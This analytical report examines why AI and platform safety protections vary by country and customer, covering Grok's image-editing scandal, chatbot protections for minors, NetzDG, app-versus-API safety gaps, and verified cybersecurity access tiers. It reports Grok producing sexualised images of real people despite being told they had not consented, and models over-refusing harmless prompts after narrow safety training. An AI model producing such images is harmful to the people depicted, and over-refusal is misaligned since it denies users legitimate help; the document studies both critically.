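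Lack of resources is a poor explanation for why protection was missing earlier. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. But if xAI could add a working filter in days, it could probably have added one in May.

### The worldwide limit and the local one

X made two promises in its statement of 14 January, and *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes both in full. The first was that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, wherever the user was. The second was that X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in such clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X didn't list those jurisdictions, and an AFP report carried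 by SpaceDaily said it wasn't immediately clear where the block would apply.

Scrutiny explains the worldwide limit better than local law does, because X applied the limit even where the edits were legal. The Grok account posted its images publicly, so a journalist in London could find a failure wherever the user lived. Victims and users can also live in different countries. If X had blocked only users in Indonesia, someone in Texas could still have used Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo. A regulator that wants to protect its own residents therefore needs a limit on users everywhere, which also benefits people in countries that applied no pressure. This resembles the Brussels effect, but it depends more on where the victims live than on the size of the market.

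The geoblock is what one would expect from a company that wants to keep the feature wherever the law allows it. It is weak protection, because users in any country X left out can still use the feature to target an Indonesian actress. A wider ban also risked reducing engagement. On 6 January, X's head of product said that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. If a safeguard drives away this activity, the company loses engagement in addition to paying to build it.

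RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted before many Western governments, so the first countries to act don't fit a simple division between core and periphery. None of the three is among X's richest markets, but blocking Grok got the company's attention. According to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), Malaysia's regulator met company representatives on 21 January. The Philippines lifted its ban that day, after officials checked the new safeguards and said they were satisfied. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports that Indonesia kept its block until 1 February and obtained a written promise of stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and procedures for handling incidents.

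I doubt these governments could have achieved as much alone. They acted in the same fortnight as the EU, the UK and California, and X had already announced its main changes before it met the Malaysian government. It isn't clear that users in the three countries got any protection that users elsewhere didn't.

### Whether the limits held

Both promises covered Grok on X but not its separate website and app. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that the morning after the announcement, the Associated Press could still edit images without paying on X, the website and the app. On X, the AP used an "Edit image" button instead of asking the Grok account.

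Reuters ran a larger test, published in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photos of themselves and one another wearing clothes and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) about two weeks later. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable.

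ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. Their developers face much the same laws as xAI and had access to much the same data, so the difference is due to company policy. However, Wired had reported in December that new image tools from Google and OpenAI could also put real people in bikinis. The two companies may have tightened their rules after seeing what happened to X, or the requests may have differed.

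Reuters didn't report its British and American results separately, so the test can't show whether the geoblock worked. The Associated Press did get bikini images from a free account in California, where the attorney general believed xAI was breaking the law.

The limits on X itself also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a reporter who got intimate images of himself from the app, the website and the chatbot on X. Most of the outcry had been about women and children. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Wired still found sexualised deepfakes on Grok's website months later.

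Protection was therefore strongest in the public posts on X, where outsiders could see the results and regulators had clear powers. The DSA covered X but not Grok's website or app, and AI Forensics warned in January that pressure on X would leave the same abilities available on both. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that, under British law, Ofcom also couldn't investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images. Because visibility and legal reach coincided, this case can't show which mattered more.

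The Grok case may also not generalize to other companies. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) calls Grok the only mainstream model marketed as sexually permissive. A developer that sells itself on safety has more to lose from a scandal and might respond sooner.

Even a limit that works may send some users elsewhere. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against intimate deepfakes, and the largest website for them closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared activity on a request board on the forum 4chan after these events with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison groups chosen to match the board's earlier activity. Posts on the board rose well above the control, and 86% of those sampled asked for sexual deepfakes. The evidence is modest because the board deviated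 most among the ten groups compared, which would happen by chance one time in ten, and because 4chan had just been offline for 11 days.

### Later legal outcomes

Legal proceedings have moved far more slowly than the product. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. The inquiry was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules as much as it needs to enforce existing ones.

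Ofcom's case also remains open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, where it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. While gathering evidence, Ofcom had found a problem not directly connected with the Grok reports: some accounts could see pornography on X without proving the user's age. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's power to demand information and its credible threat of a fine were enough to secure the change without needing press coverage.

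California Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that xAI stop making and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A month later, he told Reuters that xAI still allowed paying subscribers to make some sexualised content, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped.

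X changed Grok within two weeks, long before any of these authorities could reach a decision. But if the investigations end without consequences, xAI and its competitors may take the next one less seriously.

### Protections for minors

The first big changes to protect teenagers from chatbots followed American lawsuits. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A year later, after more families had sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died at 16, sued OpenAI, which launched parental controls for ChatGPT about five weeks later.

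OpenAI offered those controls to users generally, although the lawsuit was American. Once it had built a setting that linked a parent's account to a teenager's, it had little to gain by withholding it from families in Brazil or Kenya. But parents still have to know the setting exists and understand it.

Meta's response was more uneven. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. That October, Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters and planned to introduce them first in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia, all rich, mainly English-speaking countries with active regulators or courts. Revenue and scrutiny could each explain this choice. Language doesn't explain India's absence, because many Indian teenagers use Instagram in English. Law alone doesn't explain the list either,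 since Canada had no online safety law comparable to Britain's or Australia's.

In January 2026, when Meta was about to face trial in New Mexico over child safety, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide, before the controls were ready. Switching a feature off takes less local work than translating, testing and supporting parental controls, which may be why the suspension was global and the planned controls weren't.

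New laws played a part, but companies sometimes went further than the law required. In 2025, California passed a law that requires chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have restricted children's access to chatbots, but about two weeks later Character.AI announced its own restriction. Lawsuits probably influenced the company more than the bill did, though it may also have wanted to prevent a tougher bill.

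Age prediction is harder to interpret because regulation delayed it in the EU and OpenAI also had a commercial motive for introducing it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, which would be hard to offer without telling adults and children apart.

The order of these changes broadly fits the scrutiny explanation, but the evidence comes from a handful of large American companies. Teenagers' use of chatbots was also growing quickly, so incidents were probably rising along with lawsuits. Even a company that ignored publicity would have had more reason to act in 2025 than in 2023.

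### Meta's fact-checkers

Pressure weakened a safeguard when Meta decided to end independent fact-checking in the United States. Zuckerberg announced the decision on 7 January 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump had threatened him with prison in a book published the year before. Trump said "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to such threats.

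Nothing else that might explain the change had shifted much. There was at least as much English training text as in December, the United States was still Meta's richest market, and no new law had made fact-checking harder. Political pressure to drop the fact-checkers had risen in one country, the United States, and Meta dropped them there first. Government attention probably helped give Americans extra protection against misinformation, but it could also lead to the removal of that protection.

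Meta may have had other reasons for replacing its fact-checkers with Community Notes. The new system is cheaper because it relies on unpaid users, and X had already used it for years. Zuckerberg also said that the fact-checkers had been politically biased. A company that sincerely preferred the new system might try it at home before extending it. But these reasons had existed for some time, so they don't explain the timing as well as the election does.

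Fear of foreign regulators may explain why Meta kept fact-checkers abroad, at least in the EU, where the DSA requires large platforms to deal with risks to elections. But Meta also kept them in countries whose regulators had little power over it, which looks more like a phased rollout. On the same day, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct worldwide, so people outside the US lost some protection because of a change in American politics.

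### Germany's platform law

Germany's 2017 law threatening social networks with large fines, usually called NetzDG, offers a better test because researchers could compare people it affected to different degrees. In 2015 the justice minister, Heiko Maas, demanded that social media companies enforce Germany's existing laws against hate speech. He judged their response insufficient and proposed NetzDG. It applied to platforms with more than two million users, and its penalties took effect on 1 January 2018. Much of the speech it covered was already illegal, so the law mainly raised the penalty for ignoring illegal posts.

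Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected every available tweet containing the word "refugee". Google's Perspective software gave each one a toxicity score, which roughly represents the share of people who would find it offensive. They then compared users who had posted toxic tweets before the law with users who hadn't:

effect = (toxic users after − toxic users before) − (other users after − other users before)

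Suppose the average score fell from 40 to 30 among toxic users and from 20 to 18 among the others. The estimated effect would be a fall of 8 points, because the toxic users' average would probably have fallen by 2 points anyway.

Toxicity fell by 19% among users who had been in the most toxic quarter, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). I put more weight on the 5% because the researchers chose the first group for its high scores before the law, and people with extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. Choosing people by the party they follow largely avoids this problem. An earlier draft (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) gave a similar figure, 4%, for far-right users.

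The data contain only tweets that stayed up, so the fall reflects both tweets that Twitter removed and tweets that users decided not to write. The study can't separate the two.

A worldwide tightening of Twitter's rules could have produced the same pattern, since it would also have affected toxic users most. A comparison with Austria helps rule this out, because Austrians post in the same language but weren't subject to the German law. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* describes this design. Andres and Slivko used it in 2021 and, according to Jiménez Durán and colleagues, found that AfD followers' tweets became less toxic relative to those of comparable Austrians.

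This is the clearest evidence so far that pressure in one country can change what happens within a single language. Germany and Austria share a language, so the amount of German text can't explain a difference between them. Both countries are also rich, so revenue per user is a weak explanation. If Twitter's German-speaking moderators also removed more Austrian posts in response to the law, the comparison would understate its effect.

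The law may also have reduced violence. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared 10,080 anti-refugee incidents between 2016 and 2020 across municipalities with different numbers of AfD Facebook followers per resident. After the law, incidents fell by 1% more for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between municipalities) in followers per resident. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. The researchers conclude that the law probably made attacks harder to coordinate without changing people's minds.

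Other changes at the time matter more for this result. Far fewer refugees were arriving by 2018, and attacks had already fallen from their 2016 peak. The researchers found that municipalities with many AfD followers and those with few had followed similar trends before the law, and the result held when they accounted for the number of refugees and the AfD's 2017 vote. They also built a synthetic control for Germany from 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year. However, countries record hate crimes differently, and a change in how German police classified them could affect this estimate.

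Stricter moderation doesn't seem to have driven users away. The affected platforms' user numbers rose by an estimated 8.1% relative to other platforms and other countries. This increase supports Mukherjee and Mathew's argument that protection can be good for business, but it doesn't show that the platforms profited, because reviewing complaints takes a lot of paid staff time.

Nobody knows how much legal speech the platforms also removed. In its 2020 evaluation, the German government said it lacked the data to judge the quality of removal decisions. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no increase in tweets about censorship, but users whose posts disappear may not complain on the same platform. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, acknowledge that removing posts can distort debate and suggest using language models to soften hateful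 wording instead. That would let more people keep speaking, but it would also let a company's model rewrite what they say.

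## Differences between customers: the public, developers, companies and governments

Two people can type the same words to the same model, in the same language and country, and get different protection. One may be using the developer's own app and the other a product that another company built on the API. A bank's security team or a government agency may have a version with fewer restrictions. A shortage of training text in some languages can't explain these differences, and local law explains only a few of them.

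### The same model in the app and through the API

In Anthropic's July 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5 gave safer answers with the claude.ai instructions than through the API without them, but it refused harmless requests slightly more often.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Bare API | claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers to single harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Refusals of single harmless requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
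| Safe answers to single requests that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm | 99.28% | 100% |
| Safe answers to single requests that suggest a risk of disordered eating | 96.89% | 99.67% |
| Appropriate behaviour throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% |
| Appropriate behaviour throughout long conversations about child safety | 86% | 99% |

On single harmful requests, the model failed two and a half times as often through the API as in the app. But long conversations matter more, because people in crisis rarely send just one message. Claude Fable 5 had an even wider gap in conversations about suicide, at 58% on the API and 96% in the app, although the API figure could be off by 14 percentage points.

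The instructions may not explain all of the gap between Anthropic's claude.ai and API results, because reasoning may account for some of it. Opus 5 always reasons before it answers on claude.ai, while the API figures combine runs with and without reasoning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grok was much safer with reasoning.

Before the release, Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 gave people in crisis long, roundabout answers, sometimes with too much detail, and speculated about diagnoses. They saw this mainly on the bare API. Anthropic rewrote the instructions for claude.ai, its own consumer product, which meaningfully reduced the problem there.

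There are innocent reasons for this difference. Anthropic can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer and may introduce new faults. Some API customers, such as clinicians and researchers, also need franker answers than the public does. That need explains only part of the difference, because hardly any of these customers would want a model to give a suicidal user a rambling reply. Anthropic also publishes both the faults and the instructions that address them, so a careful developer can use the same instructions.

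A lower score is less worrying where vulnerable people are unlikely to use the model. Claude Mythos 5 behaved appropriately in 54% of the long conversations about suicide, the lowest of the five models tested. Anthropic doesn't offer the model on claude.ai, and most of the people who use it are security specialists at work.

### Responsibility when another company builds the product

Anthropic's usage policy requires business customers that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards, but in its system card, Anthropic only encourages such safeguards for products that people may use in distress. A company that builds a companionship app for lonely adults therefore has considerable freedom to decide how the app responds to a suicidal user.

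The law also divides responsibility. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has to document it for the companies that build on it, and those companies are responsible for their own systems. American courts have not yet decided how far up the supply chain liability extends. In the Florida suit against Character.AI, a judge ruled in May 2025 that the family could also sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the argument.

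This division can leave both companies with too little reason to act. If a small company's chatbot fails, a journalist will probably name that company and may not know whose model it uses. The AI developer is therefore less likely to face a costly failure (p in the earlier model). The small company is more likely to face one, but it can't lose more money than it has. Shavell gives this limit as one reason to prefer safety rules to lawsuits.

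Developers supervise their customers' customers much more closely in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security teams models with fewer blocks, but the teams need separate approval for each service they offer to clients. Clients may receive finished work that the team's staff have reviewed, or use a product that doesn't let them direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. OpenAI doesn't let approved customers extend their access to outside users, and refers them to a separate partner programme.

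Developers can control how their models are used further down the supply chain when they want to. They could have good reasons to do this more tightly in cybersecurity, since security firms are easier to vet than every company that builds a chatbot, and one misused hacking tool can hurt thousands of strangers. But a cyberattack would also draw government attention to the developer, while people may never connect a death to the model behind an obscure app. Because severity and scrutiny both predict tighter control in cybersecurity, this comparison doesn't show which one explains it.

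### Fewer blocks for verified customers

A request to find a weakness in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. Classifiers assess only the request and the surrounding conversation, so strict ones also block defenders. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, said that default safeguards had prevented staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from using leading models while responding to a security incident.

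Checking who the customer is can reduce this over-blocking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, and the company now runs two tiers under the name Daybreak. Anthropic has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
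| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research |

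OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through the top tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

Daybreak Blue made so little difference because it removes the outer filters but doesn't change the model's training, which still led the model to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained differently. The test also used only the most sensitive requests, so it is weak evidence of how much Daybreak Blue helps with ordinary defence, the tier's purpose.

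Some of the entry rules are clearly about risk. Anthropic requires stronger login security, company-controlled devices and background checks for its higher tiers, and it bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in all of them. Other rules favour established organisations. A company's in-house testers can qualify by showing the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. A smaller testing firm can qualify instead if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. A firm in London could meet these requirements fairly easily, but they may be hard to meet in a country with few certified testers.

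Individuals are at the greatest disadvantage with the newest models. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's stated criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company can demonstrate more easily than an unknown researcher. However, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program could also meet that criterion.

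Paying is not enough to get access from either company. OpenAI says a purchase doesn't guarantee approval, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. But Anthropic excludes users of its free plan, even though it asks individual applicants for a government-issued ID and may ask for a live selfie. A payment card adds little to that as proof of identity. X's decision to reserve Grok's image tools for subscribers had the same weakness as a safety measure. The cost of running the models explains Anthropic's rule better than risk does.

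Monitoring also varies by customer. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its programme so that it can look for misuse, but organisations with an exemption for its most capable models can use them for internal work without having their data kept. An individual has less chance of negotiating such terms. The exemption protects the organisation's confidential data but removes some of the protection that monitoring would have given to anyone harmed by its staff.

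### Who received early access under Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. It instead gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic therefore decided who got the protection of early access. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no plan to make that model generally available.

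Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States. Nine are technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike. The other two are a bank, JPMorganChase, and a nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations received access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's approach, which lets a wider group of defenders apply.

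In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including in new sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them.

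The Financial Times obtained a partial list from a person familiar with the matter. Business Today (2026) and Capital Brief together name 15 countries from it: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. All except India are high-income countries. None is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia, although the list may be missing a country or two.

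Anthropic's criterion explains much of this pattern. If the aim is to protect the software that most people depend on, it makes sense to start with the companies that write it, and most of them are in rich countries. Their repairs also help people elsewhere, such as someone in Nairobi whose phone runs software that Google or Apple fixes. Free Press Journal lists the payment network Swift among the new partners, and banks across the world use Swift.

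But the criterion doesn't fit the list perfectly. Well over 100 million people use Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, and Brazil isn't on the list. A threshold based on the number of people affected also works against small countries, since an attack that shut down every hospital in Rwanda would fall far below it. The threshold has the same weakness as the volume rule. A company seeking revenue or trying to satisfy allied governments would choose much the same list as Anthropic's criterion produces, so the list alone can't establish a motive.

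The money given to open-source projects is evidence against a simple revenue explanation. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits across the project and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It added $35 million in credits in August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Volunteer maintainers bring in almost no revenue, but credits cost a company less than their face value and introduce new users to its product. In the same announcement, Anthropic let companies on Enterprise plans scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs without direct access to the model, which lowers the risk of misuse.

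The American government then overrode Anthropic's choices. Bloomberg had reported on 1 June, in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider* (2026), that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body with access to Mythos. Later that month, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reported on 19 June, in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, that the American companies Cisco and Dragos still had the Mythos preview but ENISA had lost it. Anthropic restored the suspended models on 1 July.

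Europe's regulators are among the most demanding in the world, yet Europe's security agency lost its access within weeks. This happened because of American law, not scrutiny or revenue, and that law can be used to cut off any foreign customer of an American developer. The US government also helps decide who gets the most powerful tools, because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with it. An engineer who tests the power grid in Chile or Kenya would presumably need that approval too.

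In some countries, people couldn't use even the ordinary product. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, writes that until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a country of more than 100 million, had to get around a regional block to use Claude. The country's digital ministry credited the change to its own outreach to Anthropic, but neither side explained why the block had existed or why it ended.

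### Governments as customers

Governments can buy access that the public can't. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified American public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. To pass verification under the general rules, government testers have to name their team, confirm that someone with authority approves each test and show evidence of their skill. A company's in-house testers must do all this and also prove that the company has an established security programme.

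Much less is public about models for intelligence and defence. When Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies in June 2025, it said the models refused less often when working with classified material. There is a good reason for this, since an analyst may need a summary of a terrorist's messages. But outsiders can't test a model that runs on a classified network, so they have to rely on the developer and the agency to check that it refuses the right things.

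In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed the terms for using Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Critics questioned how much those limits would restrict the Pentagon, because the agreement also allowed all lawful uses.

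These restrictions protect people the state might watch or attack, who aren't the customer and can't easily find out how an agency uses a model. In this dispute, the most powerful outsider was also the buyer, and it wanted fewer safeguards. A company that considered only its own finances would probably have agreed, so Anthropic's refusal doesn't fit the simple model of costs and penalties. The company may have acted on principle, or it may have valued its reputation with employees and other customers more than the contract.

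### Meta's cross-check programme

Social media platforms have long treated prominent customers differently. When Facebook's systems flagged an ordinary user's post for breaking the rules, the company could remove it at once. Posts by users on a list in a programme called cross-check stayed up until additional reviewers had looked at them. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, drawing on documents from Haugen, reported that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and that an internal review had called the practice "not publicly defensible". In 2019 a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down.

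Meta asked the Oversight Board to examine its cross-check programme. In an opinion published in December 2022, the Board accepted that a platform handling so many posts makes mistakes and that a second review can prevent some of them. Meta had described cross-check as a way to protect important speech, but the Board found it "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". Decisions on posts from listed users took more than five days on average, and harmful posts could spread in the meantime.

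Facebook's cross-check program protected celebrities from having their posts wrongly removed, but it left the people they harmed with less protection. The scrutiny explanation predicts this, because newspapers will report it if Facebook wrongly removes a film star's post, while an ordinary user can only fill in a form. An explanation based on revenue predicts it too, because some of the users the program covered were business partners.

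The Board didn't ask Meta to end the extra review. It recommended putting users whose speech matters for human rights, such as journalists and activists, on a separate track from business partners, with public criteria. It also wanted Meta to hide the most harmful posts during review. Meta accepted most of the 32 recommendations at least in part.

### Which differences have a good reason

The Board's distinction also works for AI. A looser rule is easy to defend if the developer has checked a condition that lowers the risk or shows a real need, such as a tester's authority over a system, and if the rule applies to anyone who meets that condition. Anthropic's Defense Access comes close to this, since individuals can apply and the company aims to decide within two days, but it requires a paid account. It is also reasonable to restrict the most dangerous tools to organisations, which can supervise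 their staff, although this shuts out some experts who work alone.

The gap between app and API safeguards is harder to defend in crisis conversations. A suicidal person who talks to a small company's chatbot needs the same help as someone on claude.ai and is no more dangerous to others. The only difference is whose name is on the product. The gap may reflect the greater scrutiny Anthropic faces over its own app, but it may also reflect an ordinary division of labour in which each company looks after its own users. Evidence that Anthropic enforces its rules for products serving minors as firmly as its cybersecurity rules would favour the division-of-labour explanation.

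Few independent tests compare customer tiers. Romano and colleagues compared one safeguard and found that Gemini refused election questions on its website but not through the API. Most of the other figures come from the developers. Anthropic hired outside specialists to attack Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and one firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks. But those tests measured how well the safeguards resist attack, not whether two customers with the same need get the same protection.

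Tests of the bare API also can't show how many products built on it close the gap that Anthropic measured, and developers have little reason to publish tests of other companies' products. An outsider could send the same crisis conversations to the developer's app and to twenty popular apps built on the same model, if the companies disclosed which model they use.

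## What would narrow the gaps

A developer may leave a safety gap open because closing it costs too much, nobody at the company knows about it, or the company would gain too little. Removing one of these obstacles may leave the others in place. Cheaper training methods won't help Bengali speakers if developers have no reason to use them, and a legal duty to protect Tajik speakers won't achieve much if nobody can test a model in Tajik.

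### Cheaper training and better classifiers

Lemofouet and colleagues review several trials in which research teams improved safeguards for languages other than English. SEALGuard, a classifier for Southeast Asian languages, raised the rate of successful defence against harmful prompts by 48% compared with Meta's Llama Guard. The CultureGuard team trained a classifier on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. It beat models trained on translated English data and also worked in languages it wasn't trained on. ConsistentGuard was trained on only 1,000 examples but outperformed larger classifiers.

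These gains are averages over several languages, so the larger languages may account for most of them. Each team also used its own tests, which makes the percentages hard to compare.

Translation may be cheaper still. One trial found that translating a post into English and then classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. But developers building LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, found that simply translating their training data made the results worse. Singaporeans often mix languages in one sentence, and translation software may lose the slang that makes a message offensive.

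Some attempts to narrow the gaps have backfired. One team trained open models to copy an OpenAI model's refusals, but this made successful attacks up to 16.6 percentage points more common because some refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous examples made the increase smaller. Another team found that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safety training, even when all the new text is harmless, so a company needs to repeat its safety tests after adapting a model to Hausa, for example.

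A trial in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, shows how much the choice of training examples matters. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) started with SEA-Lion, a small model for Southeast Asian languages with no explicit safety training. They collected Singlish posts from local forums and used GPT-4o to write refusals to the harmful prompts. They trained the model on 25,000 examples and tested it on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts.

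| Version of the model | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Trained to imitate good answers | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus answers labelled good or bad | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| The same, but with labels only for harmful prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Trained only on pairs of better and worse answers | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

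The last version has the lowest toxicity in the table but is nearly useless, because it refused more than two thirds of harmless prompts. The researchers had pairs of answers only for harmful prompts, and the better answer was always a refusal, so the model learned to refuse. Labeling single answers instead of pairs let them include harmless prompts too. When they left those prompts out, over-blocking rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. A developer that collects only harmful examples in a new language could easily make the same mistake.

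The paper's abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction. The 99% seems to come from the refusal rate. The 8.7% is also doubtful, because the model refused 99.6% of harmful prompts, so nearly all the answers counted as toxic were also counted as refusals. The toxicity classifier may have reacted to offensive words that the refusals repeated.

The training was cheap and reduced the model's general ability by only about 3% on average. But Singlish is an easy case because it is close to English, and most of the researchers worked for GovTech, a Singapore government agency whose staff had already built a Singlish dataset and a toxicity classifier. Hausa speakers have much less to start from. The money for the work also came from a rich state rather than a large AI developer.

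### Tests by native speakers

Developers can't fix failures that their tests miss. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. A health test translated from English may contain none of the questions Indian users have about the disease.

The alternative is to have local people decide what to test. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), teams in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan wrote prompts about local law, religion and customs. Each of the resulting 6,448 prompts combines a short question with a photo. One is about packing an e-cigarette for a trip, which is unremarkable in most places but illegal in Singapore. Three people who knew the language and culture graded each answer in a sample,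 and the researchers used those grades to train and check a model that grades answers.

The models often misidentified what was in a photo or missed why it mattered locally, and the errors varied by place and language. But the teams wrote their questions in English from fixed templates, then translated them by hand. Although this makes countries easier to compare, it can't show how someone in Lahore would phrase a question in Urdu. In four of the six places, the work also depended on volunteers.

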